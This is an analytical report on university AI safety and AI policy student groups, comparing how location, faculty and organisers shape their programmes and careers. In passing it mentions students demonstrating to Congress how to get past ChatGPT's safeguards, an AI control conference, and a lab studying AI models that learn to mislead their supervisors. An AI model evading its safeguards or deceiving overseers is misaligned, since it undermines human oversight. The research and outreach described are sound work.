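Its most ambitious event was a visit to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that hosts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Robins arranged it through a friend of a friend who worked there. Members took a three-hour tour that included the agency's museum and a laboratory that uses AI to develop new materials. They also spent 45 minutes with one of the main writers of the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's guidance on handling the risks of AI systems. Robins hadn't really expected the visit to happen,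 and suggests that other organisers in the area simply email the agency.

The Accelerator also held three speaker events. Abigail Hoskin of the Horizon Institute for Public Service came on 25 February, and Mya Saint-Louis and Amy Guan of TechCongress came on 15 April. Both organisations place people in government jobs concerned with technology, and their speakers gave careers advice. On 16 April, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute spoke for half an hour on who should govern AI and took questions for 40 minutes. He then took a small group of students to dinner at the institute's expense.

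A dinner like that is much easier to arrange when the speaker works nearby. But being in Washington didn't obviously give the Accelerator more speakers. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, more than 500 miles away in Atlanta, also held three speaker events that spring, after five in the fall. It found speakers through alumni, professors, conferences and unsolicited emails, and recommends contacting speakers two or three months ahead.

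The careers advice was useful to technical students as well as policy students. Robins describes Horizon and TechCongress as organisations that help technical people get into government. A computer scientist might have got more out of those two evenings than the politics students the Accelerator was trying to reach.

### The April 2026 student conference

The largest event the Accelerator took part in was the East Coast student conference, held in Washington from 9 to 12 April 2026 with 35 participants. Speakers came from RAND and three Washington think tanks: the Center for a New American Security, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation. The conference also included workshops and informal meals to help students get into AI policy jobs in the city.

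The conference depended on Washington for its speakers, but much less for its organisers or participants. Eight students from around the country planned it, starting almost immediately after the Pathfinder retreat in California that January. Robins at first argued against holding it in spring, because less than three months seemed too short to book dozens of guests and raise thousands of dollars. Robins gives most of the credit to Tristan Williams of Georgetown and Jeremy Kintana of the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

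Robins's main contributions were helping to book the venue and bringing five GW students. If those five were the only participants from GW, about six in seven came from other universities. Students elsewhere on the East Coast could therefore spend four days making contacts in Washington without studying there, although someone had to pay for their travel.

### Why GW had no group before 2026

GW's case suggests that being near the government is not enough to produce a policy group. GW students could study AI and meet people who worked on it. GW Engineering's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the university hosted a reception, where it showed student research, for the first in-person gathering of a consortium that NIST had set up, with more than 290 member companies and organisations. GW had no student group focused on AI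 policy for another year.

Robins had been just as close to the White House since starting at GW in fall 2023, but had gained knowledge and support since then. Over those years Robins took BlueDot's governance course and spent a summer running public workshops on AI safety. In October 2025 Robins came across Pathfinder's stall at an effective altruism conference in New York, and applied and got in within a few weeks. The only part of Pathfinder's support that had much to do with Washington was Robins's mentor, who worked at a think tank there.

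Robins found plenty of interest in AI policy among GW's students and staff, but thought nobody had organised it competently. This fits the idea that a capital attracts suitable members, but they can remain unorganised for years if none of them wants to run a club.

### Georgetown and George Mason

The Georgetown AI Association displays 12 logos to show where its members have worked. Six belong to parts of the federal government with headquarters in or near Washington, including the White House, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Several of the others belong to think tanks.

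This is the best evidence that a Washington group can lead to government work. But Georgetown sends many graduates to these employers anyway, and one logo could represent a single summer intern or 20 permanent staff.

Despite its location, Georgetown's association did not run its main course, a policy fellowship, in fall 2025. Students could still meet people in AI policy through the university. Representative Jay Obernolte, a co-chair of the House task force on AI, spoke on the main campus in February 2025 (Georgetown Law, *A Conversation on AI Policy, Technology, and Public Service*, 2025). The following spring, visiting fellows at Georgetown's school of public policy took its students to Microsoft's policy centre, Meta's Washington office and New America's Open Technology Institute (McCourt School, *McCourt Students Engage With Tech Policy Leaders*).

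Members of one school at Georgetown could get such visits without joining a student group, while a group in most other cities would have to arrange them itself. This may partly explain why a capital doesn't produce more student groups, though a university that arranges many policy events could also encourage students to start one.

The George Mason University AI Safety and Governance Club, in the Virginia suburbs, offers discussions, fellowships, workshops and speakers, and lists six events. Its stated purpose is to help students shape the development and use of advanced technologies so that they are safe and good for society, which could lead a student into either technical or governance work. The club offers help finding internships and research positions but doesn't mention government in particular.

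Of these three groups, one works only on policy, one mostly on policy and one on both policy and technical work. None is mainly technical, which fits the claim about capitals. But three groups are a very small sample, and it is unclear whether American University, the University of Maryland or Johns Hopkins has a group of either kind. A large technical group at Maryland would considerably weaken the claim.

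Washington's policy courses also don't appear to be especially large. The table compares those of five American groups.

| Group | Place | Policy course | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Accelerator, GW | Washington | Writing fellowship, spring 2026 | 12 started |
| Georgetown AI Association | Washington | Eight-week fellowship, paused in fall 2025 | Not published |
| Yale AI Policy Initiative | New Haven, Connecticut | Six-week fellowship, autumn 2025 | More than 40 admitted |
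| AISST, Harvard | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Eight-week fellowship, unspecified past terms | About half of 100 or more applicants |
| AI Safety Initiative, Georgia Tech | Atlanta | Fellowship, fall 2025 and spring 2026 | About 22, then 21 accepted |

The comparison is a little unfair to the Accelerator, because its fellowship was new and required more of students than a reading course does. Still, the two largest courses in the table are hundreds of miles from Washington.

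### London's two kinds of employer

London has both the British government and a great deal of technical AI work. *Announcing Arcadia Impact* (about January 2024) gives both as reasons to build up AI safety in the city. Arcadia Impact is a nonprofit that supports student groups at University College London (UCL), Imperial College, King's College and the London School of Economics (LSE). The announcement cites the offices of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute does technical research, so a student can work on AI for the British government without going into policy.

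The student groups at the four universities differ in whether they lean towards technical work or governance. LSE has a society devoted to AI law, policy and governance, the LSESU AI Law & Governance Society. In March 2025 it planned a talk by John Minnich, an LSE academic, on technological rivalry between the United States and China, and a conversation with Séb Krier, a policy manager at Google DeepMind. Neither speaker came from the government. The society's London location probably helped it to get Krier, but because of DeepMind's presence there rather than Parliament's.

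The Kings AI Reading Group at King's has mostly technical interests. Its subjects include interpretability, reinforcement learning and attacks on neural networks, as well as AI governance and policy. In summer 2025 it met on Microsoft Teams, so members could have joined from almost anywhere, although some met for a meal in Covent Garden that June.

There is less evidence from Imperial and UCL. Thomas Walker took the AI Safety Fundamentals course in a reading group at Imperial, but his notes are undated. *AI Safety Debate*, an event page by He and Harrison, reports that 130 people attended a UCL debate on 20 February 2024 about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. That is a large audience for a student event, but people who attend such a debate could go on to either the technical or the governance track.

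Three of the universities also have general AI societies. UCL AI Society's *The Home of Artificial Intelligence at UCL* promises tutorials, research support and critical discussion of AI's effects. The King's AI Society offers workshops, competitions and consulting for start-ups. Watts's *Perfect forum* describes how Imperial's society introduces members to entrepreneurs and engineers. Counting these societies as technical AI safety groups would make London look far more technical than it is, because learning to build AI products is a different aim from making AI systems safe.

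LSE and the main campus of King's are a few minutes' walk apart, so distance from Westminster can't explain why LSE has a policy society and King's has a mostly technical reading group. The obvious difference is that LSE specialises in the social sciences, while King's teaches those and also has computer scientists who want to discuss papers.

### Who supports the London groups

London's groups have had more professional help than most. In November 2023 Arcadia received $405,254 to support effective altruism and AI safety groups at the four universities and to run a shared office, according to Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact* (2023). A further grant of about $1.6 million covered the office and the city's effective altruism groups, among other things. Both grants paid for much more than AI safety clubs, so they aren't directly comparable to an American club's funding.

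The four universities had more than 114,000 students between them, yet *Announcing Arcadia Impact* reported that their groups had long had less reliable organisers than groups at comparable universities. Over 200 people had applied to their reading groups, some of which were not about AI. As at GW, there seem to have been plenty of interested students but too few organisers.

Arcadia also ran Safe AI London, which held in-person reading groups using both the technical and the governance versions of BlueDot's course. In an interview apparently from 2025, Arcadia's co-director, Joe Hardie, told Gaspar that the project had shrunk to little more than a website and newsletter. Arcadia's staff had been busy with other programmes, although people who found the website were still interested.

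Two of those programmes give students some experience of policy. In Impact Research Groups, teams of two to four students spend eight weeks on a project with a mentor, according to Arcadia Impact's *Mentoring for IRG*. They can choose technical AI safety, AI governance or one of three subjects unrelated to AI. Hardie said that a recent round had about 40 participants across all subjects and that students were excited to do actual research. One governance team had studied how frontier AI companies should be governed.

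The Orion AI Governance Initiative is for students who have already chosen policy. It includes a full-time week of in-person teaching, followed by a two-week project. Arcadia calls this part an AI Policy Accelerator, but it has no connection with the group at GW. The teaching is quite technical and covers hardware, supply chains and some of the mathematics behind AI. Hardie thinks policy training lacks this knowledge, and Robins found the same at GW. Orion was also placing two interns at think tanks that summer. A capital ought to offer many such internships, but two is very few for 114,000 students.

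### Whether Britain's AI institute draws students to technical work

The AI Security Institute creates technical work in London. Hardie said that engineers in another Arcadia programme contributed to Inspect, the institute's open-source software for running evaluations. Most of those engineers were experienced professionals whom Arcadia already knew. Their work shows that a government body can support technical AI safety, but not that the institute changed what any student chose to study.

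Students also don't have to live in London to work or train there. Georgia Tech reports that alumni of its student group have gone to the institute. ARENA, the technical training programme whose material Nottingham uses, held a course in London in January and February 2026. It paid for participants' travel, food and accommodation, so a student in another city could attend on much the same terms as one at Imperial.

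On the policy side, some of the closest contact with government comes through programmes for officials rather than students. Imperial College London ran a nine-month AI policy fellowship in which 20 senior civil servants studied how government could use AI effectively and responsibly. Students at Imperial may benefit indirectly if their teachers learn what officials need.

Some London students even have to leave the capital for a course. CAISH, the student and professional network in Cambridge, invites people from technical and policy backgrounds to workshops there through its *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*. It expects almost all of them to live in Cambridge or London and may pay the fare from London for those who couldn't otherwise come. Governance research can also be done remotely. Arcadia's summer 2026 governance programme was entirely remote and took eight hours a week over 12 weeks,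 according to *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce Summer 2026 Cohort*. Its mentors included people from City University in London and from Virginia Tech.

London therefore offers plenty in both tracks, and the evidence doesn't show that its government has tipped students towards either one.

### Brussels as a place to visit

Brussels should be an excellent place for a policy group, because the European Union makes and applies much of its AI law there. It is unclear whether students have set one up at the city's two large universities, the Université libre de Bruxelles and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, or at nearby KU Leuven. The clearest opportunity for students is the Talos Fellowship, which brings people to Brussels from elsewhere.

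*My Experience as a Talos Fellow* describes a week that Mason-Williams, a doctoral student based in London, spent in Brussels. Fellows attended workshops on how the EU makes policy, practised pitching a new policy and learned about strategic communication. They finished the week at Place du Luxembourg, a square where people who work in EU policy go to drink. A reading group would find it hard to reproduce that kind of socialising, and a newcomer may learn the most about who does what from it.

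The week seems to have affected Mason-Williams's later work. He wrote a paper arguing that weak research standards are AI policy's biggest problem, and started helping with events for Talos alumni in London. He is also the contact for the reading group at King's, so a mostly technical group now has an organiser with some experience of EU policy. The evidence is one person's favourable account on the website of his own doctoral training centre, and he was already interested enough in policy to apply. Still, his case illustrates how a capital can influence a group in another country.

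Short residential courses are not always held in Brussels either. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, planned two technical and two governance camps in Europe for autumn 2026. According to *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!*, both governance camps were in France, and the technical ones were in France and the United Kingdom. Participants in a full-time course have little time to meet officials, so cheap accommodation may well matter more than being near a parliament.

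A European student group can also teach governance without being near Brussels. AISIG, a student group in Groningen, in the north of the Netherlands, offered both a technical and a governance course. Each took about four hours a week for eight weeks, according to AISIG's *Applications for our Technical and Governance AI Safety courses have opened*. AISIG had run a technical course the year before, so it seems to have added governance after that course went well. Many groups that start with technical courses could do the same, wherever they are.

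The entries in *Communities* for other European capitals show no clear lean towards policy. The Vienna group is for professionals working on alignment, the Paris group covers both alignment and governance, and the Berlin entry lists talks, meetups and hackathons without giving either subject priority. This is a rough check, because most of these are city groups rather than student clubs and their descriptions are only a line or two long. Still, it suggests that technical work is prominent in capitals other than London.

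### Policy courses far from a capital

Students in many other cities have started policy courses. Northwestern, near Chicago, had one in winter 2026. In Britain, NAISI's *Nottingham’s Student-Run AI Safety Group* offers a spring 2026 curriculum on governing the most advanced AI systems, and BAISC's *University of Bristol’s Student-Run AI Safety Group* lists policy, technical and core reading groups. Bristol's organisers say they base their sessions on ARENA and BlueDot's alignment course, both technical, so the policy group may get less attention than the list suggests.

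These courses cover much the same governments as courses in a capital do. AI Safety Cardiff University promises to cover British, American, EU and Chinese policy, as well as interpretability and AI law. Cardiff is the capital of Wales and the seat of its parliament, but the society doesn't mention Welsh policy. Northwestern's syllabus is similarly international. At GW, one of the best memos was about San Francisco, across the country. Students read about policy online, and what they read depends more on the syllabus and the news than on which government is nearest.

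American state capitals provide another test. The University of Texas is in Austin, where the state legislature sits, but *Communities* describes the student group there as dedicated to alignment research and discussion. If a nearby legislature were enough to turn a group towards policy, the description should at least mention policy. As with Harvard's entry, the description could be out of date, and students interested in superintelligence may care much less about a state legislature than about Congress.

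### How Georgia Tech reached Washington

Georgia Tech's group is based in Atlanta but has had a good deal of contact with the federal government. In *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, describes an exhibition it held in a congressional office building on 24 February 2025. Teams from 14 universities around the country took part, and the Center says their exhibits showed members of Congress and their staff how AI could design biological weapons or take control of armed drones. Georgia Tech students showed members of Congress how to get past ChatGPT's safeguards that month, probably at this exhibition.

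In 2025–26 the group helped organise another trip to Washington, this time specifically about policy, for organisers and especially promising members. It also took members to Berkeley for ControlConf, a conference on AI control. It evidently found travel worthwhile for both tracks. Being far from Berkeley, where many technical AI safety researchers work, disadvantages technical students just as being far from Washington disadvantages policy students.

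The group did other policy work without leaving Atlanta. It has answered federal agencies' requests for public comment, which anyone can do online. In April 2025 it designed a half-day crisis simulation with the university's Model UN club (Georgia Tech, *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation*). The simulation did not require politicians or officials to attend. Faculty played governments and AI companies responding to a possible biological attack, cyberattacks and rising international tension, and the students gave them invented press releases and intelligence reports.

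Atlanta is also a seat of government, as Georgia's state capital. In January 2025 Georgia Tech faculty helped teach state legislators about AI at the Georgia State Capitol, according to Georgia Tech (2025). The student group doesn't appear to have been involved, but in 2025–26 it listed the Georgia House of Representatives among the places where its members had found opportunities. The list also included the American Enterprise Institute and the Horizon fellowship, so members of a mostly technical group in Atlanta had found opportunities with two of the three organisations that sent speakers to GW.

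### Who gets to go

Being nearby still matters, because travel is expensive and trips have few places. A distant group could easily spend as much on one trip for a dozen people as the Accelerator spent in its whole semester. Georgia Tech's group chose members with high potential for its trip. At GW, a first-year student who had never thought about an AI career could walk across campus and hear about one.

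Travel works better for older and more committed students. Harvard University's *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026) advertises a three-day AI policy workshop in Washington in August 2026 to graduate students and alumni, but not to current undergraduates. Someone who already wants a policy career may get most of what they need from such a workshop, but a student who is only curious is unlikely to apply in June for an event in August.

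Location may therefore matter most for beginners, but the groups' results don't show this, since most of those who tried the Accelerator never became regulars. Nearby students may gain most from internships during term, but none of these groups has published how many of its members have had one. A comparison between Georgetown and Yale, for example, would need to count only internships that students found after joining.

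Technical students can also benefit from being near a capital. In March 2026 FAR.AI, a technical research organisation, held a conference in Washington for more than 200 policymakers and technical experts, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP) Conference 2026* (2026). The conference aimed to turn technical research into policies that a government could adopt. A technical group in Washington could have sent members by metro, much as the Accelerator could invite speakers to an evening talk.

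On this evidence, location mainly affects a programme's opportunities. It affects content somewhat when students visit an agency or learn how officials work, but the ordinary syllabus works well elsewhere. There is little sign that location determines whether a programme exists, since GW went without a policy group for years and Groningen, Nottingham and Atlanta all have policy courses. Washington's groups do lean towards policy, but GW and Georgetown attract many students of politics and international affairs, and the contrast between LSE and King's suggests that students' subjects matter more than their distance from a ministry.

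## Faculty, degree programmes and the supply of teachers

If students' subjects matter more than distance from a government, a university with a strong computer science department should produce a technical group, and one with a school of international affairs should produce a policy group. King's and LSE roughly fit this pattern. But a university can influence a group in several ways. Its degree programmes determine which students are on campus to apply, and its professors can supervise research or vouch for the group. The weekly discussions also need a leader, usually a student, who may have learned the subject elsewhere.

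These influences should affect different programmes. An introductory fellowship needs applicants and facilitators but can run without professors, while a research project needs a mentor who knows the field. So a university whose professors ignore AI safety could still have a thriving introductory course in either subject, and its students would notice the lack of faculty support only when they wanted to do research.

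### Georgia Tech without interested professors

Georgia Tech's student group ran a large technical course in 2024–25 even though, according to *Lessons from a Year of University AI Safety Field Building*, no professors there were actively interested in AI safety. The group did have faculty advisers, so the organisers presumably meant that no professor wanted to work on the subject. The lack of mentors mainly affected research. Outside programmes such as SPAR filled up quickly, and only the most involved members, most of them organisers, did any technical or governance research.

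Some members had already done governance research, but the group's governance work grew when it answered two federal requests for comment, one on the national AI Action Plan and one on the government's plan for AI research and development. The organisers advertised for researchers, chose about 12 members and finished after roughly three weeks of what they call "panicked meetings and writing". For the first time, they could directly include public policy students and faculty. The project then became a governance working group.

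Georgia Tech presumably already had public policy students and professors, but an introductory course on technical alignment gave them little reason to come. In this case the group's activity attracted people from a field in which the university was already strong. Advertising can also affect who applies. The organisers got their best results from mailing lists for particular majors and degree levels, so their applicants' degrees partly reflect which lists they chose.

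By fall 2025 the group had a policy fellowship. The timing suggests that the working group helped start it, but the organisers don't explain how it began.

The April 2025 crisis simulation was also one of the few activities that attracted senior faculty, even if they thought the game's conditions were ridiculous. The organisers adapted an exercise from AI Futures, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, so that staff with no technical background could play. In one scenario, AI-enabled pathogens spread across Central Asia, and the player representing China closed the borders and brought back pandemic lockdowns. Georgia Tech quotes the simulation's director, Parv Mahajan, as saying he could not have predicted that response.

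An expert on public health or national security can contribute to such an exercise without having read anything about alignment, so a group can use a good deal of faculty expertise that isn't labelled AI safety. But taking part in a half-day game is a much smaller commitment than supervising a student for a year. Mahajan also posted the university's favourable account of the event, so that account is not independent evidence of how well the event went.

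### What eight professors led to

In 2025–26 the organisers of Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative met one-to-one with about eight professors who were new to them. The group says these meetings led to several new projects, including a collaboration with the interpretability company Goodfire and interpretability work on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. At least six faculty members verbally promised to contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and the dean of the College of Computing approved the idea. The centre was still a plan when the organisers wrote about it.

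At Georgia Tech, contact with professors seems to have strengthened the technical side of the group, which was also running a policy course at the time. Both named projects are technical, and the dean runs a computing college. The organisers don't mention any governance project that came out of these meetings.

After eight meetings, the organisers were still short of mentors. They complained of a lack of faculty working on AI safety, which left people who finished a fellowship with no obvious next step. They tried mentoring six projects themselves and expected only two to produce anything publishable. They mainly blamed this on a lack of time, both their own and the participants', so more professors might not have helped much.

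Doctoral students can do some of a professor's job. Glenn Matlin, a PhD student in computer science, has recruited many undergraduate researchers from the group and considers it "like a third lab", according to Georgia Tech. The university also says that members published 13 papers at top conferences over two years that include the year when no professors were interested. At the University of Chicago, experienced organisers manage research projects. An organiser there says that they typically still need an outside mentor but take up little of the mentor's time.

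Professors' interests can also change without students' help. Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, published in November 2026, describes the work of Santosh Vempala, a senior computing professor who now says a key goal is to understand AI's dangers and form principles around them. There is no sign that the student group influenced him. In 2024, Vempala had published research on why language models hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts. So at least one professor was working on a related problem before the organisers reported that nobody was actively interested. They may not have known about the work, or may not have counted it as AI safety.

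### Do groups ask their professors?

Many organisers think groups should approach professors more. In summer 2024, organisers from 13 groups pooled their experience, and about 15 people voted on a list of claims at a workshop that August. Eight agreed that most groups were not doing enough outreach to faculty, three disagreed, and seven wanted to discuss it. The votes don't show what kind of outreach the voters meant, or whether they expected it to change what a group teaches.

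The same organisers were very confident that differences between campuses significantly affect how well programmes work, although they did not vote on this claim. They gave a cultural example, in which a group that presents itself as selective may attract students at one university and put them off at another. They didn't mention strong departments or popular degrees, so their view is weak evidence that a group's emphasis follows its university's academic strengths.

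They were more divided on research projects. Seven thought these were generally a good activity after an introductory course, and five disagreed. In their summary, they valued such projects mainly where good mentors were available, which fits Georgia Tech's experience.

Student groups can begin outreach to professors without asking them to supervise research. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* suggests telling professors about relevant funding, inviting them to speak or join a panel, and visiting their office hours if they don't answer emails. At the University of Buenos Aires, one enthusiastic faculty member sent emails vouching for a new group and attended most of its sessions. Similar help could benefit a policy course as easily as a technical one.

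Outreach to faculty doesn't always work. The founders of the University of British Columbia's group went to networking events with AI research groups, used personal connections and emailed a few professors with a public record of interest in AI safety. They found the outreach difficult, partly because they had little time for it and few professors clearly shared their concerns.

### What UBC had people to teach

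At first sight, UBC supports the idea that a group follows its university. It has over 60,000 students and a strong computer science department, and its group was mostly technical in its first year, 2024–25. Lucy and Josh report these figures:

| Programme | Term | Applicants | Places or attendance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical introduction | First | 58 | 32 places in four cohorts |
| Technical introduction | Second | 26 | Two cohorts |
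| Machine learning skills course | Second | 26 | 15 places |
| Policy reading group | Both | No application | About 5 people a session |

The first number in the table counts people who applied for a structured technical course with dinner, and the last is average attendance at a drop-in policy meeting, so the two don't show that UBC students were ten times as interested in technical work as in policy. More than five people may have come to the policy group over the year, and nobody knows how many would have applied for a structured policy course.

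The group didn't offer one because it had nobody to lead it. The founders say they chose programmes by talking to their mentors, looking at what other groups did and considering what their facilitators preferred. They admit they could have chosen more carefully. They don't mention any department's strength as a reason.

Students' interests didn't decide the content either. Most members cared mainly about present-day problems such as bias and misinformation, and wanted the group to discuss them more. The founders cared more about extinction and other catastrophes, and later focused the programmes on those, though they weren't sure how well members received the change. Both kinds of risk have technical and policy sides, so this disagreement isn't evidence that students preferred either the technical or the governance track.

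The machine learning course depended heavily on its leader, Justice, a doctoral student in computer science. He had taken part in MATS, a research mentoring programme, and had worked through the teaching material before the course began. He would have preferred to be paid to do AI safety research, but his grant application failed, and he led the course instead of working as a teaching assistant. A strong computer science department is more likely to have someone like Justice, but that person may not be free to teach.

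UBC did have some people who could teach policy. The reading group's facilitators planned sessions on California's vetoed AI safety bill, the EU's AI Act, Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, and competition law, often choosing topics that interested them. A structured course using BlueDot's ready-made governance curriculum might not have taken much more preparation, but the same people would have had to commit to a cohort every week.

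### Where facilitators come from

A facilitator needs to know much less than a research mentor. Justice thought his background helped him to answer questions, but he believed anyone who had finished the exercises and was comfortable with the common machine learning library PyTorch should be able to lead the course. Georgia Tech's fellows said it helped most if a facilitator knew about AI safety and was easy to get on with. Its organisers recommend paying a stipend to attract qualified people, which gives a group with money some control over its supply of facilitators.

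Most groups also train their own teachers, which can keep a group focused on technical work. A technical course can supply the people who run the next one, but a group starting its first policy course has no graduates of that course to teach it. In 2024–25, Georgia Tech's organisers estimated that over 90% of their organisers and engaged members had been through the introductory fellowship, which was then entirely technical. Each semester they invited promising graduates of the fellowship to become organisers.

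The supply of teachers is unreliable even for technical courses. At UBC, only one participant from the first term's four cohorts wanted to facilitate in the second term. A group that relies on its own graduates could easily run out of teachers, especially when its founders leave, as UBC's did after a year.

A new policy facilitator can learn elsewhere, however. Before founding the Accelerator, Robins learned from BlueDot's governance course and a summer of running workshops, neither of which depended on what GW taught. Online courses like BlueDot's probably weaken the link between a university's strengths and its student group, because a student at an engineering university with no public policy department can still learn enough to lead a policy discussion.

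### GW's technical professor and its policy group

GW is the best test of whether professors determine a group's emphasis, because it had faculty in both technical safety and governance. Jeffrey Ding taught a course on AI and great-power relations in the school of international affairs. Daniel Egel-Weiss taught one on AI and biometrics policy, drawing on experience lobbying state governments. Shi Feng taught a course in the computer science department and ran a technical AI safety lab for graduate students. Robins says all three courses filled up early.

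GW's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving awarded Feng's lab $820,000 to study when and how AI models learn to mislead the people supervising them, and that Schmidt Sciences also supported the work. GW announced this on 26 February 2026, as the Accelerator was starting its programme. The lab was a plausible source of technical mentors for GW students, but the Accelerator still had no technical track.

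A simpler explanation is that Robins knew more about policy than about technical subjects. Robins emailed dozens of professors and administrators to ask for support or publicity, but the group had already decided to work on policy.

Robins arrived at GW intending to study political science but switched to mathematics and graduated in it in May 2026. Robins's reading and teaching about AI were a much better guide to the group's focus than the mathematics degree, which would have suggested a technical group.

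GW's many politically minded students could also explain the choice, since Robins designed the group partly for them. A technical founder at GW might have struggled to fill a course, or might have found plenty of computer scientists nobody had yet invited. So GW is good evidence that a technical professor doesn't produce a technical track, but much weaker evidence that the founder mattered more than the students.

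### Penn's missing policy teacher

The University of Pennsylvania (Penn) had an active AI safety group until late 2024. In *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* (August 2026), Hazem and galchen2 asked for people to help revive it. They wrote that Penn had an AI major, an AI centre and another centre, ASSET, devoted to "Safe, Explainable, and Trustworthy" AI. ASSET had run an AI safety reading group that summer, mostly for people who were not undergraduates. Hazem and galchen2 thought dozens of people at Penn had relevant technical expertise.

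Despite Penn's technical strength, they wanted someone to lead a fellowship, "esp. a policy-focused one?" The question mark suggests the plan was tentative. They may have thought technical facilitators would be easier to find, or just wanted to teach policy.

Penn's promotion of AI did not keep its old student group active. The university's fourth annual AI Month is due in April 2027, so the first was presumably in 2024, the year the group was last active. The revived group had two mentors and two organisers, both undergraduates about to start their second year. Penn's law school must have people who could lead a discussion of AI regulation, but the organisers may not know any of them.

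### Organisers or institutions?

The table sets out what each explanation would have led one to expect at these four universities.

| University | Its academic strengths suggest | What its organisers knew suggests | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Georgia Tech, 2024–26 | Mainly technical | Mainly technical | Technical course, then a policy course as well |
| UBC, 2024–25 | Technical | Technical | Technical courses and a small policy reading group |
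| GW, spring 2026 | Either | Policy | Policy only |
| Penn, August 2026 | Technical, at least in part | Unknown | No course yet; organisers sought a policy facilitator |

GW is the only case where the organisers' knowledge gives a clearer prediction than the university's strengths, and it supports the organiser explanation. At UBC the two explanations make the same prediction, but the founders' account of how they chose programmes also suggests that the choice depended on who was available to teach. Penn is weak evidence against the institutional explanation. Organisers' knowledge and preferences seem to be a better explanation than the university's faculty for which introductory courses a new group offers.

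An organiser's background is not a fixed limit on a group's programme. In April 2026, Georgia Tech's group was running a policy course, although both of its co-directors were computer science students. The group's founder, Gaurav Sett, went on to a doctorate at the RAND School of Public Policy. Organisers can evidently become interested in policy while running a technical group, or find someone else to teach it.

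The university probably matters more for who applies and for what members do after the first course. AISST could hardly have attracted as many law and government students if Harvard had no professional schools, and Georgia Tech's new faculty projects followed the strengths of its computing college. Universities also influence which organisers a group gets. A campus with many programmers will usually produce a founder who can program, which makes it impossible to tell whether the founder or the campus made the group technical.

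Organisers also wrote most of this evidence, and they would probably notice their own decisions more than the make-up of the student body. A better test, which UBC could provide, would follow one group through a change of leaders while its departments and professors stayed much the same. The UBC founders' successors planned to add a project to each "technical and governance program", which suggests that they meant to run some kind of governance programme. If they ran one in their first year, new facilitators would be a more likely reason than a change in the university.

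## Which emphasis leads more students into the field

A group choosing between a technical and a policy course to bring as many people as possible into AI safety or AI governance would need to know how many students each kind of course leads into the field who would not have entered it otherwise. Robins estimated this number at three or more for the policy-only club at George Washington, but no group appears to have estimated it for both a technical and a policy track.

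### Students who would have come anyway

The number of students who get jobs in the field doesn't show how many careers a course changed, because some students would have found those jobs without it. In an invented example, two courses are the same size, and ten people from the technical course get jobs in the field, while five from the policy course do. If eight of the ten had settled on AI safety before they applied, and only one of the five had, then the technical course changed two careers and the policy course changed four. Nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the course.

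Keen students make it hard to count how many people a group has led into the field. At Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, almost everyone who has completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to work in AI safety long term, showed an interest early on. The organisers conclude that groups should focus on a few highly motivated people. That may be right, but those people are also the most likely to have entered the field without a group.

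The group's success stories suggest that the answer varies. Parv Mahajan had dinner with one of the organisers, became an organiser himself within about a week, and is now chief of staff at METR. Glenn Matlin was already a doctoral student doing his own research when he met the group, and is now starting an organisation. One reader commented that the group had played a substantial role in introducing them to the subject, which they went on to pursue full time.

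Larger surveys have the same gap. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. But that survey covered only people already in the field, not students who attended a group and then did something else. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced more than 600 current fellows and alumni of nine technical and governance fellowships and found that around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. Its author was still looking for collaborators to estimate how many would have done so without a fellowship.

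### Georgia Tech's placements

More than 15 members of Georgia Tech's group found paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety in 2025–26. The organisers call it an outlier year. They named 13 destinations, which divide roughly like this:

| Kind of work | Destinations |
| --- | --- |
| Technical | METR, Anthropic's fellowship, Meta's alignment team |
| Policy | Horizon fellowship, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, American Enterprise Institute, Georgia House of Representatives |
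| Either | MATS, Astra, ERA and Pivotal fellowships, SPAR projects, grants from Coefficient Giving |

Policy does surprisingly well here for a group that offered about three times as many technical places as policy ones. But the organisers published no counts by track or destination, so several people may have gone to MATS and only one to the Georgia House.

The last row probably leans technical. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 107 of the 126 people offered places for summer 2026 had selected its empirical research track. A person's job also doesn't always match their employer's field. A chief of staff at METR, for example, runs an organisation and doesn't necessarily do research.

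Dividing 15 by the year's 169 fellowship places would not give a success rate, because some of the people placed had joined in earlier years and many of the year's fellows will not look for a job until they graduate.

### What UBC's students said they intended to do

Lucy and Josh, who founded the University of British Columbia's group, tried to measure directly whether their technical introduction changed participants' career intentions. In autumn 2024, they asked participants after the first and seventh (final) sessions to rate anonymously, on a five-point scale, their agreement with the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." They received 22 responses after the first session and 16 after the last, and report that the difference in answers wasn't big.

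Josh had hoped that students put so little thought into their careers that good arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect many of them. The result surprised him, and as a facilitator he hadn't had the impression that people were changing their plans either.

The result is weak evidence even about UBC. Because the answers were anonymous, the founders couldn't track how each person's answers changed. If the six missing people were mostly the least interested, average agreement could have risen without anyone changing their mind. On the other hand, participants first answered after a session of the course, so the comparison leaves out any effect of that session. The many members who cared more about present-day harms might have planned a career in AI ethics, which the survey statement didn't cover. Josh forgot to repeat the survey in the second term, and nobody surveyed the policy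 reading group, so the survey can't show which track leads more students into the field.

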